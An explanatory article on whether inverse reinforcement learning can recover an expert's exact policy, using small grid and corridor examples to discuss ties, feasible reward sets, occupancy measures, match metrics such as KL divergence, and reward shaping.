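# Can inverse reinforcement learning reproduce an expert's policy exactly?

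## What inverse reinforcement learning does

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers an agent's reward function from its behavior. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation, and an engineer can train a new agent on the inferred one. The new agent can act exactly as the original did if the inferred reward leaves a single best action in every situation and that action is always the one the original agent takes, but nothing in the general method guarantees this. Closely matching the original agent's performance is easier than matching its every action. Abbeel and Ng (2004) showed in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that their algorithm performs nearly as well as the agent it learns from, even though it may never recover that agent's reward.

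### A world of four squares

Most work on IRL describes behaviour with a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of an agent that acts step by step. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) defines an MDP by five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities p(s′|s,a) that give the chance of landing in state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function R(s,a), and a discount factor γ. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

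In a two-by-two grid, the agent starts in square A, at the lower left. B is above A, C is to the right of A, and the goal G is at the upper right. In each square the agent can move up, down, left or right, and a move into the outer wall leaves it where it was. Entering G gives a reward of 1 and ends the run, and every other move gives 0. Transitions here are deterministic, so each p(s′|s,a) is 0 or 1.

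A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, an action or a probability for each action. To compare policies one adds up the reward they collect, multiplying each later step's reward by another factor of γ. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives one step late counts as 0.9, and two steps late as 0.81. Roughly 1/(1−γ) steps matter, which here makes ten. The value of a policy π from state s is the expected total:

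V^π(s) = E[R(s₀,a₀) + γR(s₁,a₁) + γ²R(s₂,a₂) + …], starting from s₀ = s.

The action value Q^π(s,a) is the same total for an agent that takes action a first and follows π from then on. An optimal policy has the highest value possible in every state. Its action values, written Q*, satisfy an equation that one can solve by working backwards from the goal:

Q*(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) max Q*(s′,a′),

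where the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and the maximum over the actions a′ available there.

In the grid, moving right from B or up from C gives an immediate reward of 1, so both squares have an optimal value of 1. The agent can reach either square from A in one step, so A has an optimal value of 0.9. Bumping into a wall wastes a step, which multiplies the value by 0.9.

| Square | Up | Right | Down | Left |
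| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| B | 0.9 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.9 |
| C | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |

An agent acts optimally if it takes an action with the largest number in its row. B and C each have one such action. A has two, up and right. A state with more than one such action is a tie. Gammelli and colleagues note that an MDP may have several optimal policies, all with the same optimal value.

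### Running the problem backwards

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward and looks for a good policy. In *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, proposed the reverse, which is to find the reward function that an agent is optimising. The observer has measurements of the agent's behaviour over time and in varied circumstances, measurements of what the agent senses, and a model of the physical environment, including the agent's body. Part of the motive was scientific, since people and animals pursue goals, but their reward functions can't be observed directly and are hard to guess.

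Two years later, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) stated the problem for MDPs and gave three algorithms for it. Ng and Russell kept the interest in natural systems and added a practical use, apprenticeship, in which a machine learns a skill by watching someone who has it. Researchers have since come to call the observed agent the expert, though it need not be perfect. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines the problem as finding the reward that "best explains" the expert's policy or recorded behaviour, given the whole MDP except its reward. Each method needs a rule for choosing the best reward because many rewards fit any given behaviour. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal.

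Reproducing the expert then takes two stages. Suppose the expert in the grid goes up from A and right from B. An observer first infers a reward, say 1 for entering G. A planner then uses that reward to compute the table above and reads a policy off it. A policy that the planner computes from scratch on the finished reward is called a retrained policy, and it is the one to compare with the expert's.

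In the best-known early success of inverse reinforcement learning, as Arora and Doshi recount, researchers recorded an expert helicopter operator and inferred the operator's preferences over 24 features of the flight. They then used reinforcement learning on the inferred reward to teach a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres.

Algorithms often interleave these stages. According to Gammelli and colleagues, most IRL methods repeatedly adjust the reward, find the best policy for it, and compare that policy with the expert, stopping when little changes. This produces a policy as well as a reward. Because the policy developed through all the earlier versions of the reward, its resemblance to the expert is only indirect evidence of what a new agent would learn from the final reward alone.

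### Why not simply copy the actions

Behavioural cloning is a more direct way to reproduce an expert's actions, because it infers no reward and needs no planner. It treats the expert's recorded behaviour as labelled examples, with each state as the input and the expert's action as the label, and fits a policy to them by supervised learning. Parr (2024) gives the method as "Just copy what the teacher does" in *Learning From Observing Behavior*, written for students at Brown University.

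Inferring a reward and then planning with it is less direct than copying the expert, but the reward can still guide behavior when the environment changes. If a wall is placed between B and G, a clone of the expert still goes up from A and then pushes right against the wall forever, collecting nothing. A planner with the inferred reward goes right and then up, and collects 0.9 as before. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a robot that must cross a city quickly after seeing an expert's routes. A clone learns to turn right at a particular junction, but not what to do at junctions the expert never passed. An IRL method might learn that the expert prefers roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, and those preferences apply on any street.

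Russell made this argument from the start. As Arora and Doshi describe it, even a slight change in the environment, such as noisier transitions, is likely to make a learned policy unusable, and there is no straightforward way to revise it, while the reward can be reused unchanged. Ng and Russell called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, 2018). The agent's body or the rules may also change. A robot arm, for example, cannot always make the movements of a human arm. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, consider experts who give demonstrations in a simulator for use in the real world, where the dynamics differ and there are extra constraints.

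Even when nothing changes, a clone makes small errors that take it to states the expert seldom or never visited, where it makes larger ones. This mismatch between the states in training and the states in use is called covariate shift. One remedy is to let the clone act, ask the expert what it would have done in the states the clone reached, and retrain the clone on the original and new data together. This requires the expert to still be available.

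The argument from change depends on what the inferred reward captures. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of IRL and imitation in the study of travel, accepts that a planner can reuse a reward for safety or road type when the destination changes. But it argues that transfer succeeds only if the reward captures a stable preference, rather than congestion, sensor artefacts or the opportunities of one city. The same problem can arise in the grid. Suppose the observer had inferred a different reward, 1 for the action "right" in square B and 0 for everything else. This fits the expert's run from A in the original grid. Once the wall is up, a planner with this reward still earns a reward of 1 for each push right in B, so it walks there and pushes right for ever, just like the clone.

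*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that, with transitions and discount factor fixed, any reward that solves its estimation problem gives the same difference in value between two policies as the true reward does. The true reward is therefore unnecessary for ranking policies in the environment where the expert acted, and the paper's heading for this result is that behaviour cloning suffices. The true reward is needed to make predictions under other transitions or another discount factor, and to interpret the reward itself.

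### What the observer knows

IRL methods make different assumptions about what the observer has, so results for one kind of input may not hold for another. The most informative input is the expert's full policy, meaning the expert's action, or action probabilities, in every state. Ng and Russell assumed this input in two of their three algorithms. One assigns a separate reward to each state of a finite problem, and the other builds the reward from a weighted sum of features to handle state spaces that may be infinite.

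Their third algorithm uses only a finite set of trajectories, each recording one run as a sequence of states and actions. They rightly called this the more realistic case. Nobody has a table of what a typical driver would do in every possible motorway merge, but Arora and Doshi point to a public data set, NGSIM, with the paths of real cars on entry ramps.

More recordings cannot reveal the expert's full policy if the expert never visits some states. An expert who always goes up from A never reaches C, so a million runs reveal no more about its choice in C than ten do. In Lazzati and Metelli's formulation, an infinite data set amounts to knowing the policy only in the states the expert reaches. To learn about C, the observer would need runs that start there or an expert that sometimes wanders there.

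The classical procedure also assumes that the observer knows the transitions, as one does in a grid. Ng and Russell's first experiment used a five-by-five grid with the start at the lower left and the goal at the upper right. According to the replication by Shaz-5, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, each move had a 30% chance of going in a random direction, and the method used both the expert's policy and the transitions. A map can supply the transitions for much larger problems. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* cites industrial work on road networks with hundreds of millions of states.

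If the transitions are unknown, the observer cannot solve the equation for Q* directly and has to estimate each policy's value by running it many times and averaging the results. Parr considers the algorithm Ng and Russell proposed for this case an important first step, but not very practical or efficient. A method that models the transitions incorrectly may also treat an accidental outcome as one the expert wanted.

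### Where exactness can be lost

Differences between the retrained policy and the expert's can arise when the observer chooses a reward, when it makes estimates from data, and when a new agent optimises that reward. Fixing the problem at one step does not fix it at the others.

Choosing a reward comes first because no amount of data removes the need to choose. Lazzati and Metelli stress that the expert's reward remains ambiguous even to an observer who knows the policy exactly, and that rewards which agree on the observed behaviour can lead to different policies in a new environment, as the two rewards in the walled grid did. The set of candidate rewards may also be too small. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a problem well-specified if some reward in the set yields exactly the expert's distribution of trajectories when an agent acts on it in the way the method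 assumes, and misspecified otherwise. If the candidates in the grid reward only entering G, no size of reward will make "up" better than "right" in A, so the method cannot reproduce the policy of an expert who firmly prefers the upper route.

Estimation error is a more familiar problem, and it comes from observing only a finite number of runs. If the expert goes up from A with probability 0.7 and right otherwise, an observer could easily see anywhere from five to nine moves up in ten runs. The standard error of the estimated probability is √(0.7 × 0.3/10), or about 0.14, for ten runs and about 0.014 for a thousand. More runs tend to bring the estimate closer to 0.7, but no finite number guarantees that it will be exactly 0.7, and a method that fits a reward to the estimate passes the error on.

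The last stage can fail even when the others have gone perfectly. The Gradient explains that the policy computed from an inferred reward may differ from the expert's because the inferred reward need not be the true one. Even the true reward would not guarantee a match. A planner given the expert's actual reward, 1 for entering G, and complete knowledge of the grid finds "up" and "right" tied in A, and its choice depends on an incidental detail such as the order in which the program lists the actions. In larger problems no one can fill in the whole table, so the new agent learns by trial and error and stops at a policy that is only approximately optimal, which may differ further from the expert's. The odd reward for "right" in B, which left an agent pushing against a wall, does reproduce the expert's run exactly, because it makes "up" the only best move from A.

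## What it means for a learned policy to match an expert's

The odd reward for going right from B reproduces the expert's run from A, but not necessarily its policy. Suppose the expert would go straight up into the goal if it were ever in C. A planner with the odd reward would instead go left from C and back round through A to B, because only going right from B gives a reward. Whether the two agents have the same policy depends on whether they must act alike in every state or only in those reached from A.

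### From identical policies to equal value

Two policies are identical if, in every state, each action has the same probability under both. Under a looser standard, they only need to match in the states the expert reaches. The policy produced by the odd reward meets this looser standard in the grid.

The looser standard has an equivalent form in terms of how often an agent does each thing. The occupancy measure of a policy π, as Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, define it, is

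ρ_π(s,a) = π(a|s) Σ γᵗ P(s_t = s | π),

where the sum runs over all time steps t. It is the discounted number of times the agent takes action a in state s. With γ = 0.9, the expert's occupancy is 1 for "up in A", 0.9 for "right in B" and 0 for everything else.

If two policies act alike in every state the expert visits, their occupancies are equal, because they begin in the same states and move to the same next states with the same probabilities. Conversely, dividing the occupancy ρ(s,a) by its total over all actions in state s gives the probability of action a in that state. Ho and Ermon cite a theorem that only one policy has any given occupancy measure, but in a state the agent never visits this division is 0/0, so the occupancy doesn't determine the policy there. In *Matching Multiple Experts*, Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026) account for this limit by stating only that policies with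 equal occupancy visit the same states and have the same action probabilities in them.

States the expert never visits matter when something other than the agent can lead there. Bergerault and colleagues study multiplayer games, where an opponent can change its play and steer the game into states that the expert's demonstrations never covered. They show that an imitator that matches the expert's occupancy exactly may then incur a loss proportional to 1/(1−γ), which is the largest possible in such games, up to a constant factor.

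Equal occupancy also means equal value under every reward, since a policy's value is the sum of ρ(s,a)R(s,a) over all states and actions. This guarantee is useful when the expert's reward is unknown. *Of Moments and Matching* (2021) defines the imitation gap as the expert's value minus the learner's, and points out that a learner closes the gap under any reward if it matches every expected total on which the expert's value could depend.

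Two policies have equal occupancies if they have equal values under every reward function of state and action. If the reward is 1 for "up in A" and 0 otherwise, a policy's value is its occupancy for that state-action pair. The same holds for every other pair, so two policies with equal values under all such rewards have equal occupancies throughout.

Two policies can have the same value under every reward in a restricted class and still differ. Suppose there are three squares in a ring and the starting square is chosen at random. A policy that always moves clockwise and one that always moves anticlockwise each spend a third of their time in each square. Any reward that depends only on the square gives them the same value, yet they disagree in every state. A reward for moving clockwise would give them different values. Bergerault and colleagues construct a three-state game in which two policies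 also visit the states equally often, but one earns an average of 2/3 per step and the other loses 1.

This problem arises when the observer can see the expert's states but not its actions. *Learning from Observation* (2025), a survey of methods for this setting, notes that matching how often the expert visits each state does not in general produce similar behaviour. It describes an alternative, matching pairs of successive states, which in the ring would reveal the direction of travel. Similarly, when rewards are restricted to weighted sums of a few features, different policies can have equal values.

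The weakest standard is equal value under the expert's true reward alone, which is what Abbeel and Ng aimed for. It puts one condition on the whole policy, so many policies can satisfy it. In the two-by-two grid, going up then right and going right then up are both worth 0.9. They share no state-action pair, and a reward for visiting B would give them different values. Equal value also doesn't require either policy to be good, since two agents can lose the same amount through different mistakes.

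### Measuring a near match

Most retrained policies match only approximately, and researchers measure the mismatch in several ways that can disagree sharply.

The simplest measure is action agreement, the share of states in which two policies choose the same action. The states counted can vary. Arora and Doshi describe learned behaviour accuracy, which counts only the state-action pairs in the demonstrations. Ratia, Montesano and Martinez-Cantin (2012), in *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare the best actions of expert and learner across the problem's states. Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, count the states where the learner's action is suboptimal under the true reward, so a learner that breaks a tie between optimal actions differently from the expert makes no error. An agent could therefore make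 no errors by Brown and Niekum's count and still score well under 100% on the other two measures.

For policies that act with some randomness, it makes more sense to compare probabilities. The total variation between two distributions P and Q is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. If the expert goes up from A with probability 0.7 and the learner with probability 0.5, the total variation is 0.2. The same formula applies to whole runs and to occupancy measures. Bergerault and colleagues use the sum without halving it. They note that if rewards lie between −1 and 1, the learner loses at most d/(1−γ) in value, where d is this distance between the normalised occupancies. With γ = 0.99 and a distance of 0.001, the learner loses at most 0.1.

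The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is more sensitive to rare actions. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* applies it to entire trajectories. The transition probabilities are the same for both agents and cancel, which leaves

D_KL = E[Σ log(π_E(a_t|s_t) / π(a_t|s_t))],

with the expectation over the expert's runs. For the choice between 0.7 and 0.5 this is 0.7 log(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 log(0.3/0.5), or about 0.08. If the learner instead always goes up, the total variation is a modest 0.3, but the KL divergence is infinite, because the expert sometimes does something the learner never does. The same paper also uses the squared Hellinger distance, which never exceeds the KL divergence and is at most 2.

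KL divergence can come very close to zero in small problems. The documentation for econirl, an IRL software package, reports a policy KL of 0.000 on a 12×12 grid for a method with a linear reward, and 0.014 for one with a neural-network reward. The first figure is rounded to three decimal places, so it does not prove that the policies are identical.

With real demonstrations, nobody knows the expert's exact probabilities, so researchers often report the learned policy's negative log-likelihood on the expert's recorded actions instead. If the expert chooses randomly, this number is above zero even for a perfect copy. For example, if the expert picks between two actions with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, an exact copy averages 0.61 per choice.

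Other measures compare the policies' values. Arora and Doshi define the inverse learning error as ‖V^{π_E} − V^{π̂}‖, the size of the difference between the expert's and the learner's values across the states under the true reward. The error is zero if the policies are the same, but also if they differ and are both optimal. Computing it requires the true reward, so it suits tests in which the experimenter wrote the reward and hid it from the method.

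The expected value difference, a closely related measure, is still commonly used. *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it to evaluate its methods on 32×32 grids with 50 objects. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (2021) computes it for both the optimal policy under the inferred reward and the policy the method itself produces. Only the first calculation tests a retrained policy. Both papers compare the learner with the optimal policy under the true reward, not with the expert, so an exact copy of an imperfect expert scores worse than an agent that corrects the expert's mistakes.

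### Ties in a three-by-three grid

Suppose an agent crosses a three-by-three grid from the lower-left corner to the upper-right, moving only right or up. It receives a reward of 1 for entering the goal, and a move into the outer wall uses a step but leaves it in place. Each shortest path consists of two moves right and two moves up, in one of six possible orders.

In the top row only "right" is best, and in the right-hand column only "up" is. In the other four of the eight non-goal squares, including the start, up and right are tied because they lead to the goal equally fast. An agent given the exact true reward can therefore still differ from an expert who always makes the same choice in each square. If the agent chooses at random between tied actions, as Brown and Niekum assume a stochastic optimal policy does, it is certain to match the expert in four squares and has an even chance in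 each of the other four. Its expected agreement is (4 + 4 × ½)/8, or 75%, and its chance of matching the expert in all eight squares is 1 in 16.

The 75% figure is an average over ties broken by coin flips. A planner that breaks ties by always picking the first action in its list could agree with the expert in half the states, all of them, or somewhere in between, depending on how the expert breaks ties. These disagreements don't lower the policy's value, because the action gap, the difference in value between the best and second-best actions, is zero at a tie.

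With an obstacle in the centre square, only two shortest paths remain, one round each side. Moving into the obstacle wastes a step, so the squares below and to the left of it no longer have ties. Of the seven non-goal states, only the start still has a tie, so the expected agreement rises to 6.5/7, or about 93%. The chance of complete agreement rises from one in 16 to one in two.

An obstacle helps when it removes alternative routes, but not when it creates them. For example, the start could be in the middle of the left edge and the goal in the middle of the right edge, with moves allowed in all four directions. On the open grid, the only shortest path runs straight through the centre, so an optimal agent always takes it. Blocking the centre creates two equally long detours, so an agent that breaks ties at random follows the expert's route only half the time.

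Enlarging an open grid makes exact agreement less likely. In a ten-by-ten corner-to-corner task, two actions tie for best in 81 of the 99 non-goal states, and there are 48,620 shortest paths. An agent that breaks ties at random agrees with a fixed expert in 59% of states on average. An agent that made the opposite choice at every tie would agree in only 18% of states but reach the goal just as quickly.

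### One wrong turn in a corridor

A corridor of 100 cells, with a goal worth 1 just past the last cell, shows the opposite failure. The expert starts in cell 1 and always goes right. The learner does the same except in cell 60, where it goes left, so it moves back and forth between cells 59 and 60 and never reaches the goal. It agrees with the expert in 99% of states. With γ = 0.99, the expert's value from the start is 0.99⁹⁹, or about 0.37, and the learner's is 0.

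Occupancy is a better indicator of the mismatch here than action agreement. The two agents behave identically for 59 steps and then separate, and the total variation between their normalised occupancies is about 0.55. The table compares complete runs of the examples. The table's inverse learning error is the largest difference in value for any state, which in the corridor occurs at cell 60. In the open grid, the expert goes right twice and then up twice, and the random tie-breaker takes this path a quarter of the time.

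| Learner | Action agreement | Total variation between runs | KL divergence between runs | Inverse learning error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open 3×3 grid, random at ties | 75% (expected) | 0.75 | 1.39 | 0 |
| Centre blocked, random at ties | 93% (expected) | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Centre blocked, always takes the other route | 86% | 1 | infinite | 0 |
| Corridor, turns back in cell 60 | 99% | 1 | infinite | 0.67 |

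The learner that always takes the other route round the obstacle agrees with the expert in six of the seven states. Each of those six states is visited by at most one of them, so in practice the learner never repeats any of the expert's actions.

The corridor is an extreme case, but Ratia and colleagues found a similar mismatch between agreement and reward in a simulated sailing task. The aim was to reach a goal as quickly as possible in changing wind, and each method learned from 5,120 expert trajectories. A version of maximum likelihood IRL agreed with the expert in 93.91% of states, averaged over ten runs, and collected a total reward of −11.76, the same as the expert. A version of policy matching also agreed in 93.91% of states but collected −416.44. A third method agreed in only 85.43% of states but collected slightly more reward than policy matching, at −395.45.

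Ratia and colleagues trace most of the lost reward to a small number of moves into the wind. The true reward gave these moves a weight of −100,000 and all other features weights between −1 and −4, so a rare mistake could outweigh everything else. Even when a learned policy equalled the expert's total reward, its actions differed from the expert's in more than 5% of states. Ratia and colleagues caution that action agreement can mislead because some wrong actions are disastrous and some states have several optimal actions.

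Even when ties between optimal actions are not counted as errors, a learner can get much closer to the expert's value without getting much closer to its actions. Brown and Niekum compared ways of choosing demonstrations for an IRL learner on 20 random nine-by-nine grids. One method used random samples to choose the demonstrations. Increasing the number of samples from one million to ten million cut the average loss of value from 1.076 to 0.555, but the share of suboptimal actions fell only from 19.6% to 18.6%. Their own method chose about 17 state-action pairs per grid and reduced the loss to 0.001, but the learner still acted suboptimally in 0.667% of states, or about one state in every two grids.

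The layout of a test also affects how much a good score means. According to Ratia and colleagues, grids with random rewards often have so little structure that a method can do well just by finding the goal, so they built one with a narrow passage beside a pit. The expert scored 0.9964 there, maximum likelihood IRL scored 0.987, and two other methods scored above 0.95. Some of the learned policies fell into the pit or failed to take the fastest way out.

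## Which rewards explain an expert's behaviour

A planner can return the expert's policy only if that policy is optimal under the reward it optimizes. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* gives an exact test for this in a finite MDP. Ng and Russell assumed that the observer knows the transitions and the expert's action in every state, and that the reward R(s) depends only on the current state.

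### Ng and Russell's condition

An expert usually takes different actions in different states. To keep the algebra short, number the actions afresh in each state so that the expert's choice is always a₁. Let P_a be the matrix of transition probabilities for action a, in which the row for state s lists the chance of landing in each state after taking a in s. R and V are columns with one entry per state, for the reward and for the expert's value. The expert collects the reward of its current state plus the discounted value of the next one, so

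V = R + γP_{a₁}V, and therefore V = (I − γP_{a₁})⁻¹R,

where I is the identity matrix. The inverse equals the sum I + γP_{a₁} + γ²P_{a₁}² + …, so its entries count the discounted visits that an expert starting in one state can expect to make to each state. Multiplying these counts by R turns them into value.

Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, derive the test from here. Imagine an agent that departs from the expert's policy once, taking a instead of a₁, and then goes back to it. It earns the same R(s) in the current state either way, so only the next state matters. The expected value of the next state is P_{a₁}V after the expert's action and P_aV after the other. The expert's policy is optimal exactly when no such departure pays in any state:

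(P_{a₁} − P_a)(I − γP_{a₁})⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a other than a₁.

The first factor is the difference between where the expert's action leads and where the alternative leads. The second counts the later visits to each state, and R gives the reward for each visit. Checking single departures from the expert's policy is enough, because if none of them increases the return, V satisfies the same equation as the optimal values, so a longer series of departures can't increase it either.

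If the inequality is strict for every state and every other action, the expert's policy is the only optimal one, and a planner that solves the problem exactly will return it. The inequality cannot be strict in any state where another action has the same effect as the expert's, because the first factor is then zero for every reward. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2019) excludes this case by assumption.

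An example with two rooms illustrates the condition. The actions are "stay" and "switch", and the expert switches when in room 1 and stays when in room 2. With γ = 0.9, an expert that starts in room 1 visits it once and then remains in room 2, where its discounted visits sum to 9, so V(1) = R(1) + 9R(2). Starting in room 2 gives V(2) = 10R(2). In both rooms the expert's action leads to room 2 and the alternative leads to room 1, so the condition is V(2) − V(1) ≥ 0, which simplifies to R(2) ≥ R(1). Any reward that is higher in room 2, by any amount, therefore reproduces this expert exactly.

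### The feasible reward set

The feasible reward set consists of all reward functions under which the expert's policy is optimal. In *Reward Compatibility*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) trace the idea to 2021 work by Metelli and colleagues, and point out that infinitely many rewards fit the expert's behaviour however many demonstrations the observer has. Their definition requires only that the expert's policy achieve the highest possible value from the starting state, whereas Ng and Russell's condition applies in every state. The odd reward for going right from B in the four-square grid meets the looser definition, but it fails Ng and Russell's condition if the expert would go up from C.

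The zero reward always belongs to the set of rewards that explain the expert's behaviour, because it makes the left side of the condition zero everywhere. Every policy is optimal under this reward, so a planner has to break ties between actions. In the four-square grid, with four actions in each of three squares, a planner that breaks ties at random would match the expert everywhere with probability 1/64. A constant reward also makes every policy optimal in a task that never ends, because the agent collects the same amount wherever it goes.

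The expert's policy is thus optimal under any reward in the feasible set, but a planner may choose a different optimal policy. Such ties can also occur under rewards that look sensible. Zhu and colleagues gave a solver the optimal policy for a 16×16 grid with five actions and some random movement. They imposed Ng and Russell's condition as a constraint and used a selection rule to pick one of the rewards that satisfied it. The recovered reward was close to the true one, with a cosine similarity of 0.85, where a random reward would score about 0. But the optimal policy computed from it matched the original in only 94% of the squares, differing in about 15 of the 256. The constraint made the original policy optimal under the recovered reward too, so the mismatches must be ties between actions or differences in value too small for the solver to resolve.

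A false reward can reproduce the expert's policy more reliably than the true one. Suppose the expert in the four-square grid goes up from A, right from B and up from C. Under the true reward of 1 for entering G, "up" and "right" tie in A. If the reward for entering G from C drops to 0.95, going right from A is worth 0.855, while going up is worth 0.9. Going up remains the best action in C, so the expert's policy is now the only optimal one. Any reward for that move between 0.81 and 1 has the same effect.

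An observer who sees only runs from A can't tell which number this is, because any value up to 1 fits, including negative numbers. If it were above 1, going right from A would be better, but the expert doesn't go right. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022). Rewards in unvisited states can take any value that doesn't make it worthwhile to leave the expert's path.

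Lazzati and colleagues also prove that no method can estimate the feasible set efficiently when the state space is large, even if rewards and transitions are linear in known features. They propose replacing the yes-or-no test with a graded one, in which a reward is more compatible with the demonstrations the closer the expert's value under it is to the best possible value. The graded test can handle large state spaces and imperfect experts, but it can't distinguish between rewards that are equally compatible. The zero reward, for example, is perfectly compatible with every expert, because the expert's value and the best possible value are both zero.

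### When no reward on states will do

For some experts, no reward in the feasible set makes the expert's policy the only optimal one. Suppose the expert in the two-room example now stays wherever it is. Its value is 10R(1) in room 1 and 10R(2) in room 2. Staying in room 1 is optimal only if R(1) ≥ R(2), and staying in room 2 is optimal only if R(2) ≥ R(1). The two rewards must therefore be equal, which makes staying and switching equally good in both rooms. A planner that breaks ties at random has a one-in-four chance of reproducing this expert's whole policy, and more data cannot improve those odds. The same is true of an expert that always switches. Of the four deterministic policies, only the two that head for a particular room can be uniquely optimal under a reward on states.

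Komanduru and Honorio describe the problem geometrically. Each inequality in the condition corresponds to a point, and a reward fits if all the points lie on or to one side of a plane through the origin. The expert's policy can be the only optimal one if some such plane has all the points strictly on one side. For the expert that stays put, the points are (10, −10) and (−10, 10), which lie on opposite sides of the origin, so no plane through the origin has both strictly on the same side. They also allow for policies that only a zero reward makes optimal. Strictly speaking, no such policies exist, because a constant reward always satisfies the condition, though it is no more useful than a zero reward.

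An engineer can avoid this problem by adding information to the state. If the state records whether the agent has just moved, penalising states in which it has makes staying put the better choice in both rooms. Skalse and colleagues note that such extra states can always replace a richer reward, but that an observer may have no data on them.

### Paying for the expert's own actions

Letting the reward depend on the action as well as the state is simpler. In the two-room example, a penalty of 1 for switching rooms makes "stay" the only optimal action, and can naturally be interpreted as the expert's dislike of moving.

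The same idea works for any expert that takes one definite action in each state. The reward is 1 whenever the agent takes the expert's action and 0 otherwise. In a task that never ends, with γ = 0.9, an agent that always copies the expert collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and no other behaviour can collect as much. An agent that departs from the expert on the first step and copies it afterwards collects 9. The action gap is therefore 1 in every state, regardless of the number of states, the position of obstacles or the randomness of the transitions, so exact reproduction is always possible in principle.

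This version can fail if runs end. In the four-square grid, an agent in B that copies the expert goes right, which earns 1 and ends the run. An agent that instead goes down to A and back up to B forever earns 1 on every second step, which is worth about 4.7, but it never reaches the goal. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* (2024) uses a reward of 0 for the approved actions and −1 for all others. An agent that copies the expert then gets a total of 0, any departure lowers that total, and prolonging the run adds nothing.

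This guarantee requires the observer to already know the expert's action in every state. If the observer hasn't seen what the expert does in C, it doesn't know which action to reward there. If it sets all the rewards in C to zero, the four actions may tie. The reward also contains no information beyond the policy, so using it in a planner amounts to behavioural cloning with an extra planning step. The planner would fail if there were a wall between B and G, just as the clone did.

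*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) shows how to build a reward from one or more policies that a designer considers acceptable. A linear program looks for a reward that gives all of these policies the same value from the start state and every other policy a lower value. It only needs to compare the acceptable policies with those that differ from one of them in a single state. It runs in polynomial time and reports failure if no such reward exists.

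A test of this method used a 4×3 grid with a goal, a fire and a 35% chance of slipping sideways. The two acceptable policies were extremely cautious, steering away from the fire and relying on slips to make progress. An agent trained on the designed reward quickly learned one of them. When the agent was trained on the usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, its final policy fell slightly short of matching either one, on average over 50 runs. As with the copying reward, the designer had to supply the policies in full.

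Even a reward on states and actions can't make a randomising expert's policy the only optimal one. If two actions are both optimal in a state, so is any mixture of them. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* gives the example of rock, paper, scissors, where no reward makes playing each with equal probability the only optimal policy. Similarly, an expert who goes up from A with probability 0.7 and right otherwise can be optimal only if the two actions are equally good, and then every other probability is optimal too. Methods that assume a soft-optimal expert, one who also values randomness for its own sake, don't have this limitation.

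### Different rewards with the same optimal policy

An inferred reward can be wrong and still produce the right policy. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every value by that number, so the best action in each state stays the best. A negative multiplier would reverse the order of the values, and zero would make them all equal.

Potential-based shaping is a less obvious change with the same effect. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state, called its potential, with 0 for states where the run ends. Then replace the reward for moving from s to s′ by

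R′(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a whole run, the terms that shaping adds nearly all cancel. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), and the second, after discounting, adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁). Later steps cancel in the same way, leaving only −Φ(s₀), which depends on where the agent starts, not on its actions. Shaping therefore shifts all the action values in a state by the same amount and preserves the gaps between them, including ties. So a shaped version of the true reward is no better than the true reward at picking out an expert who always breaks a tie the same way.

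In the four-square grid, let the potential of each square be its optimal value, which is 0.9 for A and 1 for B and C. The reward for moving up from A is now 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0, and the reward for entering the goal from B is 1 − 1 = 0. The shaped rewards are as follows.

| Square | Up | Right | Down | Left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 0 | −0.09 | −0.09 |
| B | −0.1 | 0 | −0.19 | −0.1 |
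| C | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.19 |

Reaching the goal no longer earns a reward, and the expert receives only small penalties for wasting time, but the optimal actions are the same as before. An observer who inferred these numbers would be badly wrong about what the expert is rewarded for, yet would predict its behaviour as well as someone who knew the true reward. More data from the same grid wouldn't correct the error.

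Shaping also explains why the two versions of the copying reward behave differently. In a task that never ends, giving every state a potential of 10 subtracts 1 from every reward when γ = 0.9. This turns the 1-or-0 version into the 0-or-minus-1 version without changing the optimal policy. If runs can end, the final state must have a potential of 0, so subtracting 1 from every reward is no longer shaping and can change the optimal policy.

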